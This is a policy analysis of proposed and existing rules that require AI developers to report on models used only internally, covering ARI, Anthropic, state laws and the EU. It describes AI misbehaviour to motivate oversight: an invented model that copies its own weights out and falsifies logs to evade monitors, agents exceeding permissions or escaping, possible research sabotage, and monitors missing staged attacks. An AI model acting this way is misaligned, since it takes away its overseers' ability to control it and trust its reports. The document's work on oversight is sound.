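Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants developers to report regularly without waiting for a request. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that ARI had proposed a framework to give the federal government a closer view of AI's role in developing new models. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published in August, contains a detailed design for such a duty.

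The blueprint covers developers that have started training a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Because it counts spending instead of revenue, it could cover a company like Safe Superintelligence that sells nothing. It also defines deployment to include internal use, so its safety standards and government inspections would apply to models that only staff use.

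Developers would file a confidential report every quarter on how far AI has automated their research, and another within four business days of discovering a material change in that automation. ARI modelled both kinds of report on those that listed companies send to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

The reports would rely on figures that an inspector could check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work. Staff estimates of time saved would only supplement these figures. Developers would also report what share of the AI's autonomous output a human examines, and whether reviewers have enough time, information and authority to stop a bad change. Checks by the automated monitor on Anthropic's main internal platform would not count towards that share.

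If a filing raised concerns, the regulator could inspect the developer's internal records. It could also halt internal use in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

ARI's blueprint is not a bill and would need a new corps of federal examiners, but its central idea has some support elsewhere. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose giving government and the public visibility into automated AI research. They are unsure whether governments should slow AI down, but favour measures that would have few downsides even if research automation proves unlikely.

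### Anthropic's draft bill

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises the main duties in a draft federal bill that Anthropic has privately shared with members of Congress. The bill would require the largest developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the Department would regularly review each developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to report any imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists.

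Baker Botts' summary mentions no separate report on internal use, but two provisions could still cover it. The evaluators review the developer as well as its models, so they might examine how staff use an unreleased model. A federal court could block a model's use as well as its release, which might include use by staff. But the government could seek such an order only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

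The bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Baker Botts does not name the laws, but the main provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws fall within those subjects. The states' summaries of internal use are probably a form of risk disclosure. If so, and if the bill contains no equivalent, government would receive less information about internal models than it does now.

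As of early November the bill was still an early draft and one of several competing proposals. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* quotes Anthropic's defence that the draft contains policies the company has advocated since June. The article also warns of a conflict of interest, because developers could pay the evaluators.

### What the White House Accord asks for

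On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to adopt:

- controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems
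- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems
- outside audits and evaluations, with oversight by the company's board

The controls apply during training, so they should cover a model before its release. But none of these measures alone results in a report to the government or the public. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but a company that ignored them would face no legal penalty.

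On 4 October, Trump created a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force is considering mandatory reporting for AI developers. Clayton cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing.

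His examples concern incidents. If the duty covered only incidents, a developer would have to report an escaped agent, but not that it had steadily widened the agent's permissions over the preceding months.

### Whether state laws would survive

A federal law can pre-empt, or displace, state laws on the same subject. Congress has not passed such a law for frontier AI, so the California, New York and Illinois laws stand.

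The most developed attempt is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026. It would pre-empt state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper concludes in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that this could displace all three state laws on frontier AI. Duties on internal use are particularly vulnerable to pre-emption because using one model to build the next is plainly part of development.

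The draft would replace some state requirements. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a developer's published framework would have to cover decisions about internal use. A critical safety incident would not have to involve actual harm, so developers might have to report an agent's harmless escape. However, the definition omits models that deceive their developers, which California's law covers. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping pre-emption would make the bill do more harm than good as written.

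*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's plan for federal law, would also pre-empt "state laws that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks", as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. A federal centre would develop standards for independent assessments, so that policymakers could follow how far AI is accelerating its own development. These assessments could cover internal models, but OpenAI does not want the centre to have the power to block a deployment.

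ARI proposes a narrower rule, under which compliance with federal law would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal duty covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well. For example, a 15-day federal deadline for incident reports would not displace New York's 72-hour deadline.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of laws and bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed. If Congress follows that pattern, it is more likely to require published frameworks and incident reports than the permanent examiners ARI proposes.

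### What a report should contain

The state laws require a summary of internal use without listing its contents. Charnock and colleagues offer a list of questions in four categories:

- **Capabilities:** how internal models relate to released ones, how they score on tests of AI research, where they are clearly stronger, and what share of the computing power for running models inside the company they use.
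- **Usage:** which tasks the models do, how long they run without human steering, and how much of their work on training systems a human expert reviews.
- **Safety mitigations:** what monitors and other controls exist, how the developer has tried to defeat them, and how the models score on tests for misaligned behaviour.
- **Governance:** which uses the developer bans, who has access, what rules staff follow, and how often the developer reviews its practices.

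Charnock and colleagues would start with four disclosures that they think offer large benefits at little cost or risk to companies:

1. the behaviours the developer monitors for, and how it plans to respond
2. how the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models
3. the safeguards on internal models
4. the proportion of changes to the training pipeline (the systems that produce new models) that a human expert reviews, and the method of review

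Only the last of these has to be a number. A developer could describe its safeguards in the same words every quarter, but a fall in human review from 80% to 40% would be hard to hide in an honest report. Charnock and colleagues suggest that later reports could also count the defects reviewers find.

Their list gives low priority to reporting the number of internal deployments and how long each has run. That would save developers some work but leave regulators without an inventory of models. The FDA had the same problem with tests that laboratories developed for their own use.

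Charnock and colleagues draw on two earlier proposals. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (Acharya and Delaney, 2025) recommends regular reports, along with outside evaluation or an oversight body. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan and others, 2026) focuses on signs that AI is taking over research, such as shifts of computing power and staff towards internal use. Companies could report these shifts as percentages or trends, which would show the direction of change without revealing how many chips they own.

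### What should trigger a report

The choice of trigger can change by months when a regulator learns about a model. Suppose staff start using a new model on 11 January 2027 to fix an internal website. Over the next ten weeks it takes on more sensitive work and passes several possible triggers:

| Trigger | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | The model starts editing the code that trains its successor | 8 February |
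| Change in capability | A test shows that it can break into a computer network unaided | 1 March |
| Limit on computing used | Total internal use passes a set number of operations | 22 March |
| Fixed date | The quarter ends | 31 March |

A functional test depends on what the system does. Kwon and Casper suggest asking whether the organisation relies on the system's work, whether the system can access sensitive infrastructure, or whether it runs with reduced safeguards. But regulators would usually have to rely on the developer's own account of how it uses a model.

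Capability triggers depend on evaluations, such as tests for deception or for knowledge of biological weapons. These triggers can alert officials before anyone gives a model dangerous work. Kwon and Casper warn that companies could train models to do well on the tests without making the models safer, and that officials would have to keep changing the tests as models improve. A developer that tests rarely would also discover new capabilities late.

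Existing thresholds count the computing used to train a model, while Kwon and Casper's alternative would count the computing used to run it inside the company. Records of computing use are easier to check than claims about which work matters. A limit would also cap how much a developer could use a model before having to comply. But the measure may not track risk closely, since an office model that sorts millions of invoices could exceed the limit before a research model that rewrites training code once a week.

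Fixed dates make a missing report easy to spot, but a functional or capability trigger could bring the information sooner. Using both would place a greater burden on developers, but would limit the damage if a company wrongly decided that no triggering event had happened.

Kwon and Casper also consider oversight that depends less on specific triggers. Developers would keep continuous records of how they changed each system, and regulators could inspect them periodically. This would suit models that change daily, if the regulator has staff who can interpret the records.

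### Who should receive it

A regulator can require answers, keep them confidential and penalise a developer that refuses. Kwon and Casper would add the underlying test data and methods to California's confidential summaries. They would also set standards for an adequate assessment and procedures for responding when a developer reports a dangerous capability. Without those procedures, officials could leave an alarming report unread.

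An outside evaluator can test whether a developer's report is accurate. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to safeguards that were not public. The testers found ways around the safeguards, including general methods for defeating a model's refusals, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them. A written report would probably not have revealed these flaws, because the companies did not know about them.

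To reduce the conflict of interest when developers pay evaluators, ARI would send the fees through a fund run by the regulator, limit how much of an evaluator's revenue could come from one developer, and require evaluators to rotate. Government examiners would do all the work at first, and accredited private evaluators would join them only once there were enough of them. The government would always judge for itself whether a developer's safety framework was adequate.

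The public can compare companies and hold them to their promises, but would see the least detail. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose a high-level public report and a fuller confidential one for regulators or trusted evaluators. Some facts, such as which released model an internal one resembles, could move from the confidential report to the public one after a short delay.

Some proposals call for a separate periodic report rather than a new section in the system card that accompanies a product. A system card might explain how internal models helped build that product, but it would miss their other uses, and no card would be published for a model that stayed in-house.

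### Every 90 days, or on significant change

Charnock and colleagues recommend a report every 90 days or whenever a developer's use of internal models changes significantly, whichever comes sooner. A developer that reports on 1 February 2027 would have to report again by 2 May if nothing significant changes. If it lets a model edit training code for the first time on 10 March, it would report then, and the next report would be due by 8 June, assuming that each report restarts the 90 days. ARI's version keeps the quarterly dates fixed and adds separate reports on material changes.

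It is difficult to decide which changes are significant. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney and others, 2026) proposes tying the decision to the developer's safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer would report when a change undermined that argument. A large jump in capability would call for a full report, while a quarter with little change might need only a short confirmation that the earlier argument still held.

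Charnock and colleagues add that developers should report new privileged uses even if they believe the old safety case covers them. This leaves less to the developer's discretion, because it is easier to determine whether a model has begun generating training data than whether overall risk has risen.

The approach could still miss gradual change if developers judged each daily adjustment separately. Comparing the model with its state at the last report would catch more of this drift. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that frequent changes could push companies into rushed or careless reports.

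Most of the burden should come at the start, when a developer has to list its internal models and reconcile its records. Later reports would reuse tests and documents that large developers already produce. Charnock and colleagues did not estimate the staff or money required, so the size of the burden remains uncertain.

### Penalties for missing or false reports

Kwon and Casper list three possible sanctions: fines scaled to revenue, a ban on releasing products until the developer complies internally, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems. A release ban would put pressure only on a company with products to sell, while personal liability would also work against one that releases nothing.

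All three work only if someone discovers the breach, so Kwon and Casper consider whistleblower protection essential. ARI would penalise knowingly false statements and failures to keep records, but protect developers that correct mistakes in good faith. It would also never penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone. Without that rule, a company would have a reason to avoid measuring anything it might later have to report.

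### A sample quarterly report

The one-page report below is for an invented coding model that a developer uses only internally. It covers January to March 2027, following ARI's fixed quarterly dates. It uses Charnock and colleagues' categories, and asterisks mark their four priority disclosures.

| Item | Entry | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | | |
| Relation to released models | Fine-tuned from the company's public coding model | Regulator now, public after a delay |
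| Difference from public model* | Much better at running experiments without help | Public |
| Score on research tasks | 71%, compared with 52% for the public model | Confidential |
| Share of computing for running models internally | 38%, up from 29% last quarter | Confidential |
| **Usage** | | |
| Tasks | Writes training code, runs experiments, generates training data | Public |
| Time without human steering | Usually 3 hours, at most 26 | Confidential |
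| Changes to the training pipeline* | 12,400; a human expert reviewed 40% line by line, and another model reviewed the rest | Confidential |
| **Safety mitigations** | | |
| Safeguards* | A monitor checks every action, and staff approve large training runs | Public |
| Stress test of the monitor | It missed 6 of 150 staged sabotage attempts | Confidential |
| **Governance** | | |
| Banned uses | Changing its own weights, reading customer data | Public |
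| Behaviours monitored and response* | Hiding actions or seeking extra permissions; staff suspend the agent and investigate | Public |
| Staff with access | 240 | Confidential |
| Incidents | Three agents exceeded their permissions; none reached outside systems | Public |
| Significant changes | Gained permission on 18 February to start small experiments unapproved; developer reported this on 24 February | Confidential |

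A regulator could see that 7,440 changes reached the training pipeline without review by a human expert, and that the monitor missed 4% of staged attacks. It could then ask the developer to review more changes, or to restrict the model until engineers had improved the monitor.

The public would learn that a monitor checks every action but not how often it fails, so the public part of the report is more reassuring than the full version. Charnock and colleagues think the human-review figure may belong in private summaries because it could expose gaps in oversight. ARI would require public summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight, which might include the figure. A compromise would be to publish a range, such as "between a quarter and a half".

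The regulator would also need to check the 40% figure, most simply by comparing a sample of changes with the developer's review records. ARI's proposal would give examiners access to those records.

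## One model followed through each set of rules

An invented case shows how the EU, California, New York and Illinois rules work together. A developer with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Its staff in California, New York and Dublin all begin using the model for research on 1 February 2027. The model causes an incident on 20 March, and the developer starts selling it to businesses in the US and the EU on 1 June.

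The company's revenue is four times the threshold for a large frontier developer under the state laws. Its model is twice the size at which those laws begin to apply and 20 times the size at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

The dates below rest on a few more assumptions:

- The developer has signed the EU Code of Practice. It settled the model's computing budget on 1 September 2026.
- On 20 March the model copies its own weights to an outside server and falsifies its logs to hide this from the developer's monitors. Nobody is hurt.
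- The developer discovers this the same day and accepts that it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, so it cannot avoid the state reports as OpenAI did in 2026.
- The developer sends its internal-use summaries every calendar quarter.

### What is due, and when

An asterisk marks an entry that the developer could reasonably dispute even though it plans to sell the model. The last column gives the result if the developer never sells it.

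| Due | Law | What is due | To whom | If never sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2026 | EU | Notification of systemic risk | Commission | Disputed |
| 1 January 2027 | New York | Registration | DIGIT | Stays |
| 1 January 2027 | California (already in force), New York | Frontier AI framework | Public | Stays |
| 1 February | EU* | Model Report and training summary, if internal use counts as placing on the market | AI Office; public | Disputed |
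| 23 March | New York | Incident report | DIGIT | Stays |
| 23 March | Illinois* | Incident report | State emergency agency, Attorney General | Disputed |
| 25 March | EU* | First incident report under the Code | AI Office | Disputed |
| 31 March | California | Internal-use summary | Office of Emergency Services | Stays |
| 31 March, if quarterly | Illinois* | Internal-use summary | State emergency agency | Disputed |
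| 4 April | California | Incident report | Office of Emergency Services | Stays |
| 30 April | New York | Internal-use summary | DIGIT | Stays |
| 1 June | California, New York, Illinois | Transparency report | Public | Vanishes |
| 1 June | EU | Training summary | Public | Vanishes |
| 1 June | EU | Information for builders | Companies building on the model | Vanishes |
| 1 June | EU | Technical documentation | AI Office or national authority, on request | Vanishes |
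| 1 June, or about 22 June after an interim report | EU | Model Report under the Code | AI Office | Vanishes |
| 30 June | California | Second internal-use summary | Office of Emergency Services | Stays |
| 30 July | New York | Second internal-use summary | DIGIT | Stays |
| From 1 January 2028 | Illinois | Framework and yearly audits | Public; outside auditor | May not cover this model |

The EU entry for 1 February depends on Pistillo's reading of recital 97, under which a model is on the market once its developer builds it into a tool for staff. The EU incident report has firmer support, because signatories of the Code track incidents over a model's whole lifecycle. But the developer could argue that it does not become the model's provider until June.

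The AI Act also covers the Dublin staff's tool as an AI system, but this adds no entries to the table because research is not a high-risk use.

The Illinois entries before June are doubtful for a different reason. The developer has no staff in Illinois, so until the sale nobody there builds or uses the model.

### What outsiders know on 31 May

By 31 May, staff have used the model for 120 days. California and New York have each received one incident report and one internal-use summary. Neither summary covers anything after 31 March, so the states have no routine account of the last 61 days, more than half the period.

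The summaries don't have to name the model, and they may be out of date. If the developer assessed the model in January and has not reassessed it since the incident, both states could receive a summary of what the developer believed before the model copied itself.

The AI Office knows the model exists because the notification of systemic risk concerns a particular model. It also has the developer's general safety framework and perhaps an incident report, but not the test results. It could ask for them, although the developer might dispute that the Office has this power before the sale.

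A business negotiating to buy the model in May has no legal right to see any of these documents or to hear about the incident, though it can ask. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* prohibits materially false or misleading statements about a model's catastrophic risk, and California has the same ban. The developer may therefore decline to answer, but it would be risky to claim that the model had never evaded its monitors. The transparency report it publishes on 1 June must summarise its risk assessments but is not required to include past incidents.

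The public can read the developer's framework and find the developer's name on New York's list of registered companies. If the Commission has put the model on its list of models with systemic risk, that entry may be the only public sign that the model exists. The incident should first appear in the two states' annual reports in January 2028, more than nine months after it happened. Both states anonymise and aggregate what they publish, so readers might not be able to link the incident to this developer.

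### If the developer never sells the model

Every entry for June 2027 that depends on the sale no longer applies. These are the three states' transparency reports and the EU's training summary, information for builders, technical documentation and Model Report. They include every document about this particular model that the law would clearly have made public.

In California and New York, the developer must still file the same confidential incident reports and summaries on the same dates. If it had kept its New York staff away from the model, it would have avoided only the New York filings.

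The EU result becomes much less certain without a planned sale, which was the best reason to apply the early duties. The developer can now dispute even the notification and the incident report. But if Pistillo is right, the developer owed the AI Office a full Model Report on 1 February. Depending on how a court reads one recital, the developer therefore owes either the most detailed disclosure in the table or none.

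In Illinois, no sale ever creates a link to the state, so even the audits that start in 2028 may not cover this model.

### If the model changes every week

Suppose instead that engineers modify the model every Monday from 8 February, and that each change lets it work 2% longer without human help. By 31 May they have made 17 changes, and the model can work about 40% longer than at the start (1.02^17 ≈ 1.40).

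The developer chooses both how large an increase counts as significant and which earlier version to measure it from. Its written policy sets the limit at 10%. If the developer compares each version with the one before, no change reaches that limit, but if it compares them with the model of 1 February, the fifth 2% increase, on 8 March, crosses it (1.02^5 ≈ 1.10).

In California and New York, the policy makes no difference before the sale. Kwon and Casper describe the two laws as combining quarterly summaries with triggers that each company defines for itself, and suggest that a company could choose its criteria carefully to keep gradual internal changes from triggering a disclosure. The statutes require less than this description implies. New York's framework must explain when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", but those disclosures are the transparency reports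 due on external deployment, and California's law works the same way. A change to a model that only staff use therefore cannot trigger one of these reports, however large the change is.

The only remaining source is the quarterly summaries. New York might not learn from them about a change made on 5 April until 30 July, 116 days later, and then only if the developer has reassessed the model.

After 1 June, each time the developer supplies customers with a new version, it uses the criteria in its framework to decide whether the version is substantially modified and needs a new transparency report. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if the developer ignores its own criteria. If the criteria are too lax, the state would have to persuade a court that the new version was substantially modified even though it did not meet them. New York's office could also try to define "substantially modified"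 by regulation.

The EU Code requires an updated Model Report after a material change. According to Kwon and Casper, the Code's examples include access to additional tools and an increase in the computing power used to run the model. These are easier to check than a general judgement about risk, but the developer still makes the initial decision about whether a change is material. The AI Office can now challenge that decision by asking for documents or evaluating the model.

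In Illinois from 2028, an auditor could check whether the developer had applied its own criteria, but that would not help if the criteria allowed all 17 changes.

### Testing the three gaps

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in the rules on internal deployment. It was unclear which internal systems the rules covered, developers assessed systems at fixed points even though they changed continuously, and regulators had too little information to know what to look for. Their paper covers the EU, California, New York and the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, and predates the Illinois law. In the table, "narrowed" means that a law solves part of the problem, and "closed" means that it solves all of it.

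| Gap | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear scope | Present | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| Assessment at fixed points | Narrowed | Present | Present | Present |
| Regulators' lack of information | Narrowed before a planned sale; present without one | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed, mostly from 2028 |

No law closes any of the gaps, but the paper's account of them needs several corrections.

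On scope, Kwon and Casper are too confident about the EU and too harsh on the states. They say the AI Act covers general-purpose models once the developer integrates them into a system, but this is Pistillo's contested reading, and the amendments of July 2026 did not settle the question. For California and New York, they treat "extensive" internal use as the undefined threshold for obligations, but none of the dated filings in the case depends on that word. The state laws do leave other things unclear, such as where testing ends and use begins, or how much work in New York brings a model under that state's law.

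The second gap has changed least in the states. New York has fixed filing deadlines, according to state guidance cited in the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, and these tie reporting more closely to the calendar. The EU does better because the requirements in its Code depend on changes in the model, though before a sale the developer can evaluate the model without sending anyone the result.

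The paper's third argument is that a power to demand information is of little use if the regulator does not know that a system exists. Kwon and Casper leave out the EU's notification of systemic risk, which was already law when they wrote and largely answers this objection. In the invented case, the Commission receives the notification four and a half months before staff start using the model. Its enforcement powers, which began in August 2026, let it follow up. Both the notification and the power to follow up are in doubt if the developer never plans to sell the model.

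The states have nothing equivalent, but New York's register at least identifies the companies that owe summaries. Only New York lets officials pass reports on internal use to other agencies. Kwon and Casper suggest that both states do, but the California provision reproduced by Counsel Stack leaves out the summaries. California protects some whistleblowers, which New York's act does not. The Illinois audit will be the first measure in any of these state laws to address the paper's criticism that nobody independent checks what developers write.

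### What the rules share and where they differ

All four sets of rules rely on the developer to assess its own model and recognise incidents. None clearly requires the developer to publish anything about a specific model before the sale, even after a serious incident. But a duty to report incidents can apply before release, and California and New York apply theirs to internal models without any dispute over scope.

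The rules differ mainly in how much detail they require and how clearly they cover internal use. The EU's documents describe a particular model in detail, but most are due when the model is sold, and it is uncertain whether a developer must produce any for a model it never sells. California and New York clearly require filings on internal use, but in far less detail.

The rules also define incidents differently. If the model had copied its weights openly and not falsified its logs, the developer would probably have had to report the incident only under the EU Code. If the model had only falsified its logs, the developer could still have had to report it under the state laws, but might not have had to under the Code.

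A federal reporting law could change the incident entries again. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says that New York's office may accept compliance with federal rules that are substantially equivalent to its own or stricter. The developer would then have to send New York a copy of each federal report. California's law offers the same option, but the text reproduced by Counsel Stack includes no duty to send copies. If both states accepted a federal rule, the developer would still have to send New York its report on the 20 March incident, but California might have to get the information from federal officials.

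## Arguments for and against extending the duties

Most objections to covering internal systems concern publishing information about them, so they are much weaker if only a regulator receives the report. But outsiders cannot check confidential reports, and officials may lack the power or staff to do so.

### Models that staff use before customers

Stix and colleagues argue, as do Kwon and Casper, that duties tied to release miss the most capable models during the months when only staff use them. Kwon and Casper add that competition gives companies a reason to reserve such models for work "too strategically important or risky to expose externally". In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Brennan Center for Justice, 2026), Toh likewise wants safeguards to cover risky non-public uses as well as public releases.

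Developers need revenue, so they release many good models quickly, and the ordinary duties soon apply. This argument against extending the duties is weakest for the models that worry officials most, because safety concerns can delay release. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. If a government stops a release entirely, it also postpones every disclosure that depends on the release, while staff may go on using the model.

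### Harm outside the company

Companies usually test unreleased products without hurting anyone else, but Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that AI is more like an aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and lands on people who were never passengers. The Hugging Face intrusion fits that description. Transformer also raises the danger of a malicious employee, who could launch a cyberattack using a model without safeguards or pass the model's weights to a foreign government.

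Existing law already gives victims some protection, because they can sue and prosecutors can bring charges. But a victim has to know whom to sue, and Hugging Face learned that OpenAI's agents were responsible only after the two companies compared evidence. Lawsuits are also little use when the harm is too large for any company to pay for. Common Dreams' opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* uses this point to argue for licensing, but the point also supports early reporting. Relying on existing law is therefore reasonable only when the harm is limited and the victim can identify the developer.

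### What outsiders cannot observe

Kwon and Casper stress that outsiders learn about an internal system only when its developer decides to tell them. Even basic facts are in dispute. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed", while Anthropic claims that a monitor checks every action on its main internal platform. Both statements could be true of different systems, but outsiders have no good way to find out which systems have safeguards.

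Opponents of a new duty can argue that voluntary disclosure worked well in 2026. But Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI concluded from that summer's escapes that voluntary reports were insufficient, and he asked for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate and more visibility into internal deployments.

Arnold has the better argument, because voluntary reports come only from companies that choose to make them. If a developer publishes nothing, readers cannot tell whether there was anything to report. Under a legal duty, publishing nothing would at least be a breach. Companies can also change their voluntary practices without warning. ARI's paper claims that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own safety commitments, or worked around them, in the past two years.

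### The effect on later products

Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment, because models that do research inside a company influence what it sells later and how soon. A customer who never uses an internal model may still depend on code or training data it produced.

The best reply is that the developer will test the later product before selling it, and that those tests matter more to customers than the product's history. This works for ordinary defects, but less well if a misaligned internal model has sabotaged the research. Transformer notes that such a model could simply alter a few numbers or bury inconvenient results. Product tests are also unreliable guides to behaviour in new settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative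 beyond the test's specific conditions.

Product tests do not show how quickly AI is taking over research. Governments that want to prepare for faster progress would need that information before the next product arrives.

### Trade secrets and competing developers

Reports on internal systems could reveal valuable secrets. Charnock and colleagues accept that details about computing budgets or model families could show competitors where a company is investing or alert them to a training run long before the model's release.

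xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, raised trade secrets in its lawsuit against a California law that requires public summaries of training data. Judge Jesus Bernal accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found xAI's claims "generalized" and "abstract", according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without apparent difficulty. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, add that makers of food, drugs and cars fought earlier disclosure laws with similar arguments.

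That history is a reason to be sceptical of the objection, but it does not make the objection wrong. The existence of an unannounced model can be a secret, and a public report about the model would reveal it however heavily the report was redacted. Confidential reports largely avoid this problem if the government can protect them.

Charnock and colleagues also worry that if a company publicly reported moving much of its computing power to internal research, competitors might feel compelled to do the same. Developers already send this signal voluntarily. Transformer reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had increased the proportion of its computing power devoted to writing internal code a hundredfold in six months, and Anthropic publishes figures on how much research Claude leads. A legal duty would make such figures more regular and harder to dismiss as marketing, which could increase the pressure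 on competitors. Publishing only broad ranges would reduce that pressure, and reporting in confidence would remove most of it.

### Descriptions of safeguards

A detailed account of how a company monitors its agents would help anyone trying to evade the monitors. Charnock and colleagues include misaligned models among those that might benefit. Developers train models on public text, so a published list of a monitor's blind spots could end up in the training data of the model being monitored.

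A public report can avoid most of this risk by describing the kinds of safeguard in use and leaving out their weaknesses. A regulator also needs to know the weaknesses, so the objection still applies to confidential reports. Trade associations raised the danger of theft in opposing SB 53. That danger grows with each recipient, and from 2027 a single developer may be filing with California, New York, Illinois and the EU. A single federal recipient would be easier to secure but would hold every company's secrets in one place.

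Complete secrecy would also be a security risk, because it would shut out the government testers whose findings have helped Anthropic and OpenAI strengthen their safeguards.

### Costs and discouraged research

*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that AI rules could cost businesses billions of dollars. But it drew on changes to California's privacy law and on regulations under a Biden executive order, which affect far more companies than a duty on frontier developers would.

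If reporting on internal use took ten full-time staff at $500,000 each, it would cost $5 million a year. That would be 1% of revenue for a developer at the states' $500 million threshold, and 0.1% for one with $5 billion. The figures are invented, but they suggest cost is a minor objection for the largest developers and a more serious one for a small company such as Safe Superintelligence.

Developers may find it harder to spare skilled staff than money. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the most relevant tests of AI agents are hard to run reliably and need a lot of computing power, although developers already run many of them for product releases.

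The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, warns that rules based on training compute could label harmless systems as risky and miss smaller models that do real damage, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*. This matters more for internal systems, because the same large model might sort invoices in one department and rewrite training code in another. A duty tied to privileged tasks would address the concern about harmless systems, though it would need clearer boundaries than the phrase "internal use" provides. It could reach smaller models only if lawmakers also lowered or dropped the compute threshold.

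Other opponents fear that regulation will discourage research. According to CSIS, the US government opposes state frontier laws partly because it is concerned about chilling effects on AI development. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) makes the same argument against the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, which it reads as allowing the government to nationalise advanced AI. The article predicts that fewer people will advance the frontier if the state can take over a company whose product is too good.

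That is an objection to nationalisation. A duty to report does not stop anyone from doing research, but it could discourage some useful work. A safety team that deliberately trains a model to deceive its monitors might hesitate if it had to file an alarming report after every success. California's incident definition already exempts deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, and a wider duty would need a similar exception.

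### Reasons not to look for problems

If a law burdens companies for each problem they discover, it favors those that look less carefully. Anthropic searched its test logs after OpenAI's announcement and then had to explain the intrusions it found, which a competitor that never searched would not have had to do.

The strongest objection to the state laws as they stand is that they reward developers for not assessing their systems. California requires a summary only of "any assessment" that a developer makes, so a developer that makes none has nothing to summarize. This fails one of the five tests for AI policy that Fist and colleagues propose, which is that a policy should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies.

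Charnock and colleagues reply that developers benefit from finding problems early, since doing so may prevent an accident or a lawsuit. That is true over several years, but it may not persuade a manager with a deadline this month. Better drafting would help more. Lawmakers could require a minimum set of assessments, so that companies could not avoid reporting by skipping tests, and could adopt ARI's rule against punishing truthful disclosures. Companies could still run the required tests badly, so someone has to check how the tests are done.

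### What audits, inspections and whistleblowers add

An unchecked summary can be worse than none if it reassures officials who would otherwise have asked questions. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which ARI quotes, warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and gave the example of the tobacco industry, which distorted public understanding despite the available evidence.

Suppose a developer tells the state that a human expert reviewed 40% of the changes to its training pipeline, when the true figure is 15%. An auditor could check 100 randomly chosen changes for a record of review. If the claim were true, about 40 would have one, and the chance of finding fewer than 30 would be under 2%. An auditor who found 15 would have good evidence that the claim was false.

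The auditor samples from a list of changes that the developer supplies. If the developer leaves an entire pipeline off the list, the auditor might never know, whereas an inspector with legal access to the company's systems could find it. If reviewers were approving changes without reading them, the records would look normal, so both the auditor and the inspector might miss it unless a reviewer told them.

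| Check | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | Where it exists for internal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Broken promises and false figures | Weak promises, and systems missing from the developer's records | Illinois, from 2028 |
| Inspection | Omitted systems, and records that contradict the summary | Problems that inspectors lack the skill or time to find | Not expressly in the state laws; the EU's AI Office can evaluate models, but its power over internal-only ones is in dispute |
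| Whistleblower | Deliberate concealment, and controls that exist only on paper | Problems that no employee has noticed or dares to report | California, for some employees; Illinois, from 2027 |

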